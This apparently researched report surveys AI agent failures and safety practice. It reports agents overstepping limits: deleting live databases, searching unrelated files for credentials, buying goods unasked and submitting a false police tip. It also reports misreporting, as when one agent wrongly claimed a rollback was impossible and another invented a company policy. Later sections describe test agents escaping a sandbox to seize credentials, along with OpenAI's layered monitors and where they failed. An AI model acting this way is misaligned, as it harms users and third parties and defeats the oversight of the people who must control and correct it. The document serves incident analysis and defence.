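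### How PocketOS lost its database

The founder, Jer Crane, told his side on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Together with the reply that Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, it gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It hit a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details.
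3. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's unit of storage. To do so it looked for a token, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token covered everything in PocketOS's account, so it also worked for deletions.
5. The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's API asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the live database, and Crane says it was gone in nine seconds.
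6. The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy Crane could still use was three months old.
7. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later it could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and helped its customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.
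8. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The only explanation of why the agent chose deletion is the "confession" it wrote when Crane asked. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which may or may not be the real reason. It also quoted a safety rule that it said it had broken. As quoted, the rule bans destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not clearly cover the most dangerous thing the agent could do, though the agent should still have asked first.

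### Where the accounts conflict

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens. Both may be partly right. A project token would have protected anything outside its project, but Abdelwahab does not describe one that could change domains without also being able to delete storage. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site's domains, a project token might still have allowed the deletion.

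The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane believed they were gone, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The difference was small for PocketOS during those first days, because it could not reach the copies and did not know whether anyone could restore them.

The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* described a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data. Railway, however, says PocketOS has all its data back. Crane's announcement supports Railway's account, so the two articles probably describe the situation before the recovery.

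### Bad industry design or missing access controls?

Crane blames an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete alone, access tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored separately and published recovery times. He also argues that instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard.

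An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, says the lesson is about governance, not dangerous AI. It lists four failures: a token with too many permissions, no confirmation step before deletion, backups stored with the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. It argues that a hurried employee or contractor with the same access could have done the same damage.

The first three of those failures were in Railway's service, which supports much of Crane's complaint. A small customer cannot add a confirmation step to its provider's API. But PocketOS did not have to leave a long-lived token in a file the agent could read, and it could have kept a recent backup of its own outside Railway.

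Mondaq is right that old-fashioned controls would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Its comparison with an employee is less convincing, because someone who cannot log in to a test system will usually ask a colleague before searching unrelated files for a password. Agents sometimes search, as Lim and Neo found when they left a colleague's credential where an agent could access it. A forgotten token that was a small risk for years can therefore become a larger one when an organisation starts using agents.

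A database experiment supports this. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, hid an administrator's password in a table and gave agents accounts with restricted rights. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected one of their requests. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password, though the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment. In the one task they had designed to test for it, the agents never found the password, but they guessed at administrator logins in 127 of 288 trials, and the database rejected every guess.

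The same study measured how much the surrounding system affects the damage. The researchers first ran 22 scripted mistakes, such as deleting a whole table, on four database systems without any AI model. The minimum backup set-up in each vendor's documentation recovered every tracked record that was lost. They then gave six small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine systems, without setting up any backups. On Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before it empties or removes a table, none of 432 trials ended in permanent loss. On MySQL and SQLite, 15 per cent of trials did.

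The choice of model mattered about as much: loss rates ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent across models. These rates are weak evidence about a model like Opus 4.6, which is far larger. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. Restricted accounts helped less than backups, partly because most of these accounts still let the agent delete individual records.

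### The Replit deletion

Unlike the agent at PocketOS, which had to find extra access, Replit's agent already had it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded the company SaaStr, was building an application with Replit and had declared a code freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day of the project, he discovered that it had deleted the live database. The widely repeated figures for the loss, records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, come from what the agent told him.

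The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature then restored the data, as Kaya and colleagues recount. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that he could have restored. After an accident, the person in charge should therefore stop the agent from making further changes and ask the provider what can be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This addresses the underlying weakness. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database.

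Kaya and colleagues compare both cases with one from February 2026, when a coding agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club. The agent ran a command that destroys everything listed in a file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach.

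### The lost television series

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet quoted anonymous sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. The raw footage survived, but editors have to start again.

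TV4 disputes the agent's role, though its explanation has changed. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the fullest account of the changes. TV4 first cited a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an "independently acting" AI agent and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that, according to its investigation, the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive referred questions to TV4.

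Other outlets report Lindqvist's position differently. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a flat denial, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says she did not entirely rule out AI. Her earlier statement was compatible with both versions, because giving an agent permission to delete files is also a human error, but TV4's final statement was not.

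Without logs from Mastiff's server, outsiders cannot tell whether an AI agent deleted the edit, so the case should not count as a confirmed agent failure. The only cause TV4 has confirmed is the failed backup, and a working backup would have saved the edit whoever or whatever deleted it. The story has still spread as an AI failure. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* introduces it as another case of agents deleting things they shouldn't, although it also reports TV4's denial.

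### Failures that delete nothing

Backups don't help when an agent spends money or misleads someone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card, although he had asked only for information.

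In the other case, Cursor's AI support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", told customers who asked about a login bug that the company allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Customers took the reply as official, complained in public and reported cancelling their subscriptions. Narrower access would not have prevented this, because answering customers was the agent's job.

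In a more recent case that began as a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website on 18 July 2026. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process them because all were incomplete.

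Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that the cases it has found of this kind had minimal real-world impact, but the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The agent had not been deployed to do real work, but it was using real websites, so the police bore the risk of a test they knew nothing about. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

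### Three actions that Anthropic's reviewer stopped

Failures that somebody prevents rarely become public. Anthropic described three from its own offices when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code:

- When Claude tried to publish an internal report after the failed upload described earlier, the automated reviewer refused and asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips.
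- When someone asked for read-only billing access, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

In each case Claude then found a safer route or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, and it does not say how many similar actions the reviewer let through. They are still useful because they show agents making the same kinds of mistake at a company that knows its model well. The third example also shows that an agent can create excessive access as well as find it.

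### What failed in each case

The table sorts the cases by their most important failure, though several involved more than one. For the three actions at Anthropic, it lists a fixed control that would have worked even if the automated reviewer had missed them.

| What failed | Case | What went wrong | Single control that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | False police tip | The instructions banned some actions but not submitting forms | Prevent: block test agents from submitting forms on real websites |
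| Goal | Public upload, stopped at Anthropic | The agent widened "share internally" to "publish" | Prevent: block connections to public code-sharing sites |
| Access | PocketOS | A token for managing domains could delete the live database | Limit: delay every deletion by 48 hours |
| Access | Replit | An agent under a freeze could still change live data | Prevent: give the agent only a development database |
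| Access | Billing role, stopped at Anthropic | The agent could hand out full administrative control | Prevent: let the agent grant only read-only roles |
| Approval | Operator's eggs | The agent paid without the user's consent | Prevent: require confirmation for each purchase |
| Approval | Mass shutdown, stopped at Anthropic | One session could stop thousands of processes | Prevent: require a person's approval above a small number |
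| Information | Cursor's support agent | The agent invented a company policy | Prevent: hold any statement of policy that does not link to a published one |
| Information | DataTalks.Club | The agent relied on an outdated list of infrastructure | Prevent: compare the list with the live account before destroying anything |
| Recovery | *The Challenge Sverige* | The backup failed; the cause of the deletion is disputed | Limit: keep a separate backup and practise restoring it |

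At PocketOS, a delay would have been enough to prevent the deletion, because Crane noticed it within minutes. Watching the agent probably would not have prevented it, since nine seconds is too little time to read an unexpected command and stop it.

### How researchers collect incidents

Individual cases show how an agent can fail. Researchers have also built larger collections of cases to see which failures recur, but what these contain depends heavily on the methods used to collect them.

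For their study, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against their sources and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed a person who used or encountered it.

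They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant records, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. The two repositories overlap little. In a subset of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only 6 appeared in both.

The 695 incidents include failures of chatbots and voice assistants, which the researchers included for comparison, as well as failures of agents in the sense of systems that take a series of actions with tools. The researchers classed 65 per cent of the incidents as low autonomy. Calling all 695 "agent incidents" therefore overstates the number of agent failures.

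Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records, academic papers and the press. They merged duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a working link and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record, but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent. The project's page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, a security vendor. Vendors benefit when agents look dangerous, so their data is better used to find particular cases than to measure risk.

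Kumar and colleagues say much the same about their own figures. Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved actual harm. One security blog was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis. Removing that blog's records raises the share with actual harm from 24 to 31 per cent, and removing those from the 10 largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. The share therefore depends on who publishes and is weak evidence of how agents behave.

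A third approach is to search social media for incidents. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 698 incidents of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, or of related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. This method is faster than waiting for news reports and catches technical failures that journalists ignore. But many of the posts are screenshots, which are easier to fake than a link to the original conversation.

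The same organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs a Loss of Control Observatory. By August, it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts July's total at over 300, nearly double June's. The OECD page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so a post on X can pass through the observatory, a newspaper and a language model before it reaches readers in an official-looking statistic.

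### What the collections cannot show

None of these collections counts the times an agent worked without trouble, so none can give a failure rate. Suppose one coding agent has 30 known incidents in 30 million sessions and another has 3 in 300,000. The second has fewer incidents, but its rate per session is ten times as high.

For the same reason, a rising count does not prove that agents are getting worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over their study, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest does not seem to explain the whole increase. The researchers could not rule out growing use as the explanation, because they had no figures for how many more people were running agents, or for how many more hours.

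Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. In the registry, 54 per cent of the records on fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8 per cent for systems that needed approval. This gap is weaker evidence for approval prompts than it appears, because only two of the records on systems that needed approval describe real attacks or spontaneous failures. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which seldom involve harm whatever the system's autonomy.

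Dramatic cases and those involving people with an audience are also more likely to appear in the collections. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news-based databases to over-represent stories that are novel, emotional or easy to measure. In the best-known cases, Lemkin and Crane posted their stories on X, each with a quotable apology from the agent, and the man who received the eggs was a journalist. A clerk whose agent enters the wrong delivery date in 40 orders may never notice, and would have no obvious place to report it.

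Developers know of many more incidents than the public does. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September Axios story, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that they come from both testing and real use, and that most are not known to have caused harm. This total also lacks the number of runs needed to calculate a failure rate. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, so even a low failure rate produces many incidents.

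Developers can supply the missing total against which to compare the number of failures. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for one kind of failure and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four came from security evaluations built by the same outside partner, in which a faulty set-up had connected the models to the open internet. The result is informative about that kind of failure, but it is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

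Public records are also poor evidence about which safeguards work. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely state what approval the agent needed or what it could access. Kumar and colleagues left safeguards out of their statistics because too few sources described them.

The collections are more useful for finding gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test of resistance to prompt injection. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases begin with an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records, including the Replit deletion, describe failures with no attacker. An organisation that tests its agent only against attacks would miss such failures. It could turn a public case into a test by putting an over-powerful but harmless token in an unrelated file, breaking the agent's login and seeing what the agent does. Because it knows how many times it ran the test, it can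 also calculate a failure rate, which public collections cannot provide.

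## Do developers of agents follow the published principles?

A few large developers follow many of the principles, at least on paper. For most other products, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers follow them. The broadest evidence is the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Much of the detail for 2026 comes from developers' own accounts.

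### How the Index chose and documented 30 agents

The researchers used AI models to search for candidates and found 95. To qualify, a product had to be able to act with some independence, be open to the public, be usable without engineering skills and be suitable for general tasks. Claude Code qualified because it can do other work through code, while GitHub Copilot did not because it only writes software. Each product also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

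Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using websites, documentation, demonstrations and published papers. A second person reviewed every entry, but nobody tested how the agents behaved. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23 per cent responded, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments, which the researchers incorporated into the final version.

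*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the edition covering 2024, had already reported the same imbalance, with developers publishing plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. Comparing the two editions cannot show whether disclosure has improved, because the second covers fewer products and kept only nine fields unchanged.

### What developers publish about safety

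Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. That makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56 per cent).

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
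|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs the agent, 3 to 5 once it runs | 66% |

On the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues, the user of a level 5 agent can only observe it. Developers therefore publish least about the types of agent that can run with the least human involvement. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The Manus and Moonshot AI products had information in one field each.

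Developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers point to the safety of the underlying model, which is usually from the GPT, Claude or Gemini family. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can behave very differently in different products, so evidence about the model is a poor substitute for evaluating the agent itself.

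Developers publish general statements of principle more often than test results. Of the 30 agents studied, half come from developers with a published safety framework, but 25 have no published internal safety results. Leon Staufer, who led the study, calls this a weaker form of "safety washing" in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

### Does missing information mean a missing practice?

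An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information. A company may test its agent thoroughly but show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The researchers also read only English and Mandarin documents. They found a published safety framework for just one of the five Chinese agents, but warn that the other developers may have safety practices they do not publish.

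The counts also depend on how people search and classify. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known incidents or security concerns. The later version of the paper has the same cut-off date but lists 227 empty fields and eight such agents.

Each company had a chance to point out practices the researchers had missed, and most did not. Their silence is only weak evidence that some of the gaps are real, because a company may ignore an academic's email for many reasons. Whether a safeguard is missing or just undisclosed matters less to an organisation choosing an agent, because it cannot rely on a safeguard it cannot check.

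### The seven practices, one by one

The white paper by Shavit and colleagues gives a way to compare developers. Unless otherwise noted, the product details below come from the Index and describe late 2025, so some companies may have changed their products since.

1. Suitability for the task. OpenAI's safety reports for its GPT-6.2 models cover tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, take destructive actions, exceed their permissions or hide obstacles from users, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. These are much closer to an agent's real work than tests of a chatbot's answers. HubSpot had a security firm attack its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. Perplexity published research on resisting prompt injection but no safety evaluation of Comet.
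2. Limits and approval. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying. Comet carries on without approval once the user has started it. Three command-line agents ask before actions such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in. The researchers found a documented sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents. Claude Code has since handed most approvals to its automated reviewer.
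3. Safe defaults. HubSpot requires approval by default, but a Breeze agent that starts automatically, for instance when a customer's record changes, can run without it. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit, which customers use to build their own agents, mostly offer guardrails as optional extras. OpenAI therefore leaves more of the safety work to customers who build agents than to those who use ChatGPT Agent.
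4. Legible activity. Ten agents show detailed records of their actions along with their reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell whether a customer can follow a single run.
5. Automatic monitoring. This is where practice has improved most clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI both released automated reviewers for their coding agents in spring 2026, after the Index closed. OpenAI also monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
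6. Attribution. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. Enterprise companies generally leave disclosure to their customers. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, while seven publish stable details that a website can check. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The signature proves which product sent a request, but Shavit and colleagues wanted an identifier that leads back to the user.
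7. Interruption. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that run autonomously do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. Some enterprise platforms let customers stop only all of their agents at once, which makes it expensive to stop a single faulty one. Comet's users cannot easily redirect it until it finishes, while Claude Code's users can stop it with a key press.

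The weak record on attribution has a plausible commercial explanation. A stop button protects the customer who pays for the agent, while identification mainly protects website owners and recipients of the agent's messages, who pay the developer nothing. Websites may also block an agent that identifies itself.

Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and the dispute has reached court. Perplexity defends Comet by arguing that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". That argument is reasonable when an agent reads a public page, but less convincing when it places orders, because a shop investigating a mistaken purchase needs to know whether a person or a program made it. Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many settings, so an agent that browses anonymously does not always break their principle.

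### Agents inside the laboratories

The Index covers only public products. Developers also run agents on their own systems, often with newer models and fewer safeguards, and some of the most serious failures have happened there.

The escape from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier happened in July 2026, during a test called ExploitGym. The agents used an unreleased OpenAI model. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that they coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained credentials there. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

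OpenAI recommended automatic monitoring in 2023. More than two years later, its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during these tests, in which agents were practising attacks. A list of adopted practices, like the one in the Index, would not have shown that the monitors were inactive.

OpenAI was not alone. Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet, and Britain's AI Security Institute had connected one on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these were different failures but that in each case "they weren't being monitored".

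OpenAI has since changed how it trains and watches its models. It now keeps frontier training off the live internet, isolates the computers involved and has its strongest models try to escape. Its monitoring starts with cheap checks and uses more expensive ones where they seem necessary:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI does not yet know how well they detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of the unflagged traffic to the next check.
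- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
- An investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code to work out what happened.
- For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model uses tools. OpenAI replayed the July incident with these monitors on, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the incident looked like.

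In September, a model in training exploited a weakness in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. However, according to a former employee's account in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, the system should also have stopped the model automatically and did not. Monitoring had improved since July, but stopping the model still depended on a person being available to respond.

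In an October review, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked those fixes when it published its findings.

### Staff criticism and OpenAI's reply

The former employee, David Robinson, resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped to draft the company's framework for managing severe risks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, his main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems first and strengthens their safeguards only when problems emerge.

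Robinson almost certainly also co-wrote the 2023 white paper, which lists a David G. Robinson. The Knight First Amendment Institute's biography *David G. Robinson* describes a man who co-founded the organisation Upturn and later held posts at Cornell, Berkeley and Apple University. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* gives the same career for the man who resigned, and adds that he joined OpenAI in 2023. The criticism therefore comes from someone who helped write the principles and then watched the company try to apply them.

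Robinson blames the culture of the whole industry more than any particular rule. He points out that Anthropic has admitted that incorrect settings switched off some of its safeguards. Nuclear power stations have backup systems so that one faulty part or careless employee does not cause a disaster, and he thinks AI companies have far less of this protection. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wants companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also says that before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

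A few weeks earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also resigned. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reports that Coxon warned AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This forecast about AI in general is little evidence of whether a company follows a particular safety practice today.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

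OpenAI has slowed down. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Heath's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, describes a two-week pause in training one model and a longer hold on a larger one. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a competitive market, so they are stronger evidence than a statement of principle.

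They answer only part of the criticism, though. OpenAI paused after its models misbehaved, which is the pattern Robinson objects to. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, and most of those who stay cannot speak as freely. But Robinson's main examples are incidents the companies disclosed themselves, so his argument does not depend on trusting his account of life inside OpenAI.

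### Should developers release agents before every practice is mature?

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, learns from how people use it and improves the safeguards before releasing the next one. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, its researchers argue that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full variety of real use, so testing beforehand would not reveal them.

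In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. There was some reason to expect the opposite, since a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a developer that relied on the tests alone would have misjudged how often its agents ignore warnings.

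The approach also assumes that progress is gradual. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden leap, and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, lessons from today's agents should still apply to the next ones. OpenAI also earns money from releasing agents early, so it has a reason to find this argument persuasive.

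Miles Brundage, a lead author of the 2023 white paper and OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's reasoning favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For a new kind of agent, such evidence may not exist until the agent has done some damage.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz questions the assumption of gradual progress, arguing that precautions that worked for one model can stop working for the next. The July incident fits this concern, since OpenAI concluded from it that sandboxing alone could not contain highly capable models. In a later article, he accepts that iteration can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but not if they only fix the latest symptom.

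Robinson objects that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that their consequences grow as models become more capable. After an irreversible failure, developers may not be able to apply the lesson to a next version.

OpenAI's case is more convincing for some failures than for others. When an agent buys overpriced eggs, the customer loses a small sum and the developer learns that purchases need confirmation. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and some losses are too large to accept for the sake of learning. To prevent those losses, developers need enforced limits in place before release.

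Learning from use also requires somebody to notice what went wrong. OpenAI's monitors were off in July, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip. A developer can reasonably wait until after release to improve an agent's clarifying questions or the wording of its approval prompts. Monitoring, reliable logs and a working stop control need to be in place before release, because without them the developer may not find out about a failure in time to limit the harm.

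## Where do organisations that adopt agents underestimate the risk?

A developer can build a stop control into its agent, but the organisation that adopts the agent has to decide who may use that control and when, and which accounts the agent can reach. Some of the best evidence on how adopters manage these decisions comes from financial regulators and public auditors. Most of the survey figures come from professional bodies, vendors and consultancies, many of which sell related training, tools or advice.

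### Who owns each agent, and who can stop it?

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes minimum arrangements for smaller companies, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, a record of each agent's permissions, an incident process and a kill switch. At the shop, the register entry for the coding agent might name the sales manager who wants the work done and the engineer who can revoke the agent's credentials.

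Even public bodies required to keep such lists struggle to do so. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not say why the agency had not published one earlier, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. An earlier GAO review of 20 agencies, cited in *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), found that only five had comprehensive data. These inventories cover all uses of AI, not only agents.

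Companies also have agents that nobody approved, and they can't deliberately retire agents they haven't found. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which security teams could see only about a third of the AI in use, though the vendor studied its own customers and has an interest in finding hidden AI.

*Detecting Shadow AI* also models how unapproved tools accumulate. The number per employee settles at ρ/(δ − σφ), where employees create new tools at rate ρ, tools are retired at rate δ, and existing tools lead to more at rate σφ. If δ is smaller than σφ, the number keeps growing. In one example, raising the retirement rate from 0.05 to 0.15 stops the growth but still leaves 10 tools per employee, ten times the level before agents. The model is theoretical, but it explains why an occasional clean-up may not be enough.

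The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly checking running agents against the register and denying access to any that are not on it. This fails if an agent logs in as an employee. According to a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in *The Integrator Advantage*, 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly tell human activity from agent activity.

APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025. It found that the firms had not adapted their identity and access management systems for agents. They were also weak at monitoring AI after deployment and at retiring it. APRA gives no counts, but it has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate the problem.

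### How does confidence compare with controls?

ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related fields for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025. The table adds results from ISACA's March preview (2026) and *The AI Security Gap*.

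| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | Within 60 minutes: 32%; longer: 7%; don't know: 56% |
| Do you have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems? | Yes, and tested regularly: 12%; don't know: 39% |
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm? | Board or executives: 28%; don't know: 20% |
| How do people oversee AI actions? | Approve most beforehand: 36%; review some afterwards: 26%; step in only when alerted: 11%; don't know: 20% |
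| Could you investigate and explain a serious incident? | High confidence: 43%; low or none: 27% |

Much of the confidence about halting an AI system appears untested. Of all respondents, 32 per cent believe they could do it within an hour, but at most 12 per cent both believe this and work for organisations that regularly test a documented process. Therefore, at least five in eight of the confident respondents work for organisations that do not regularly test a documented process.

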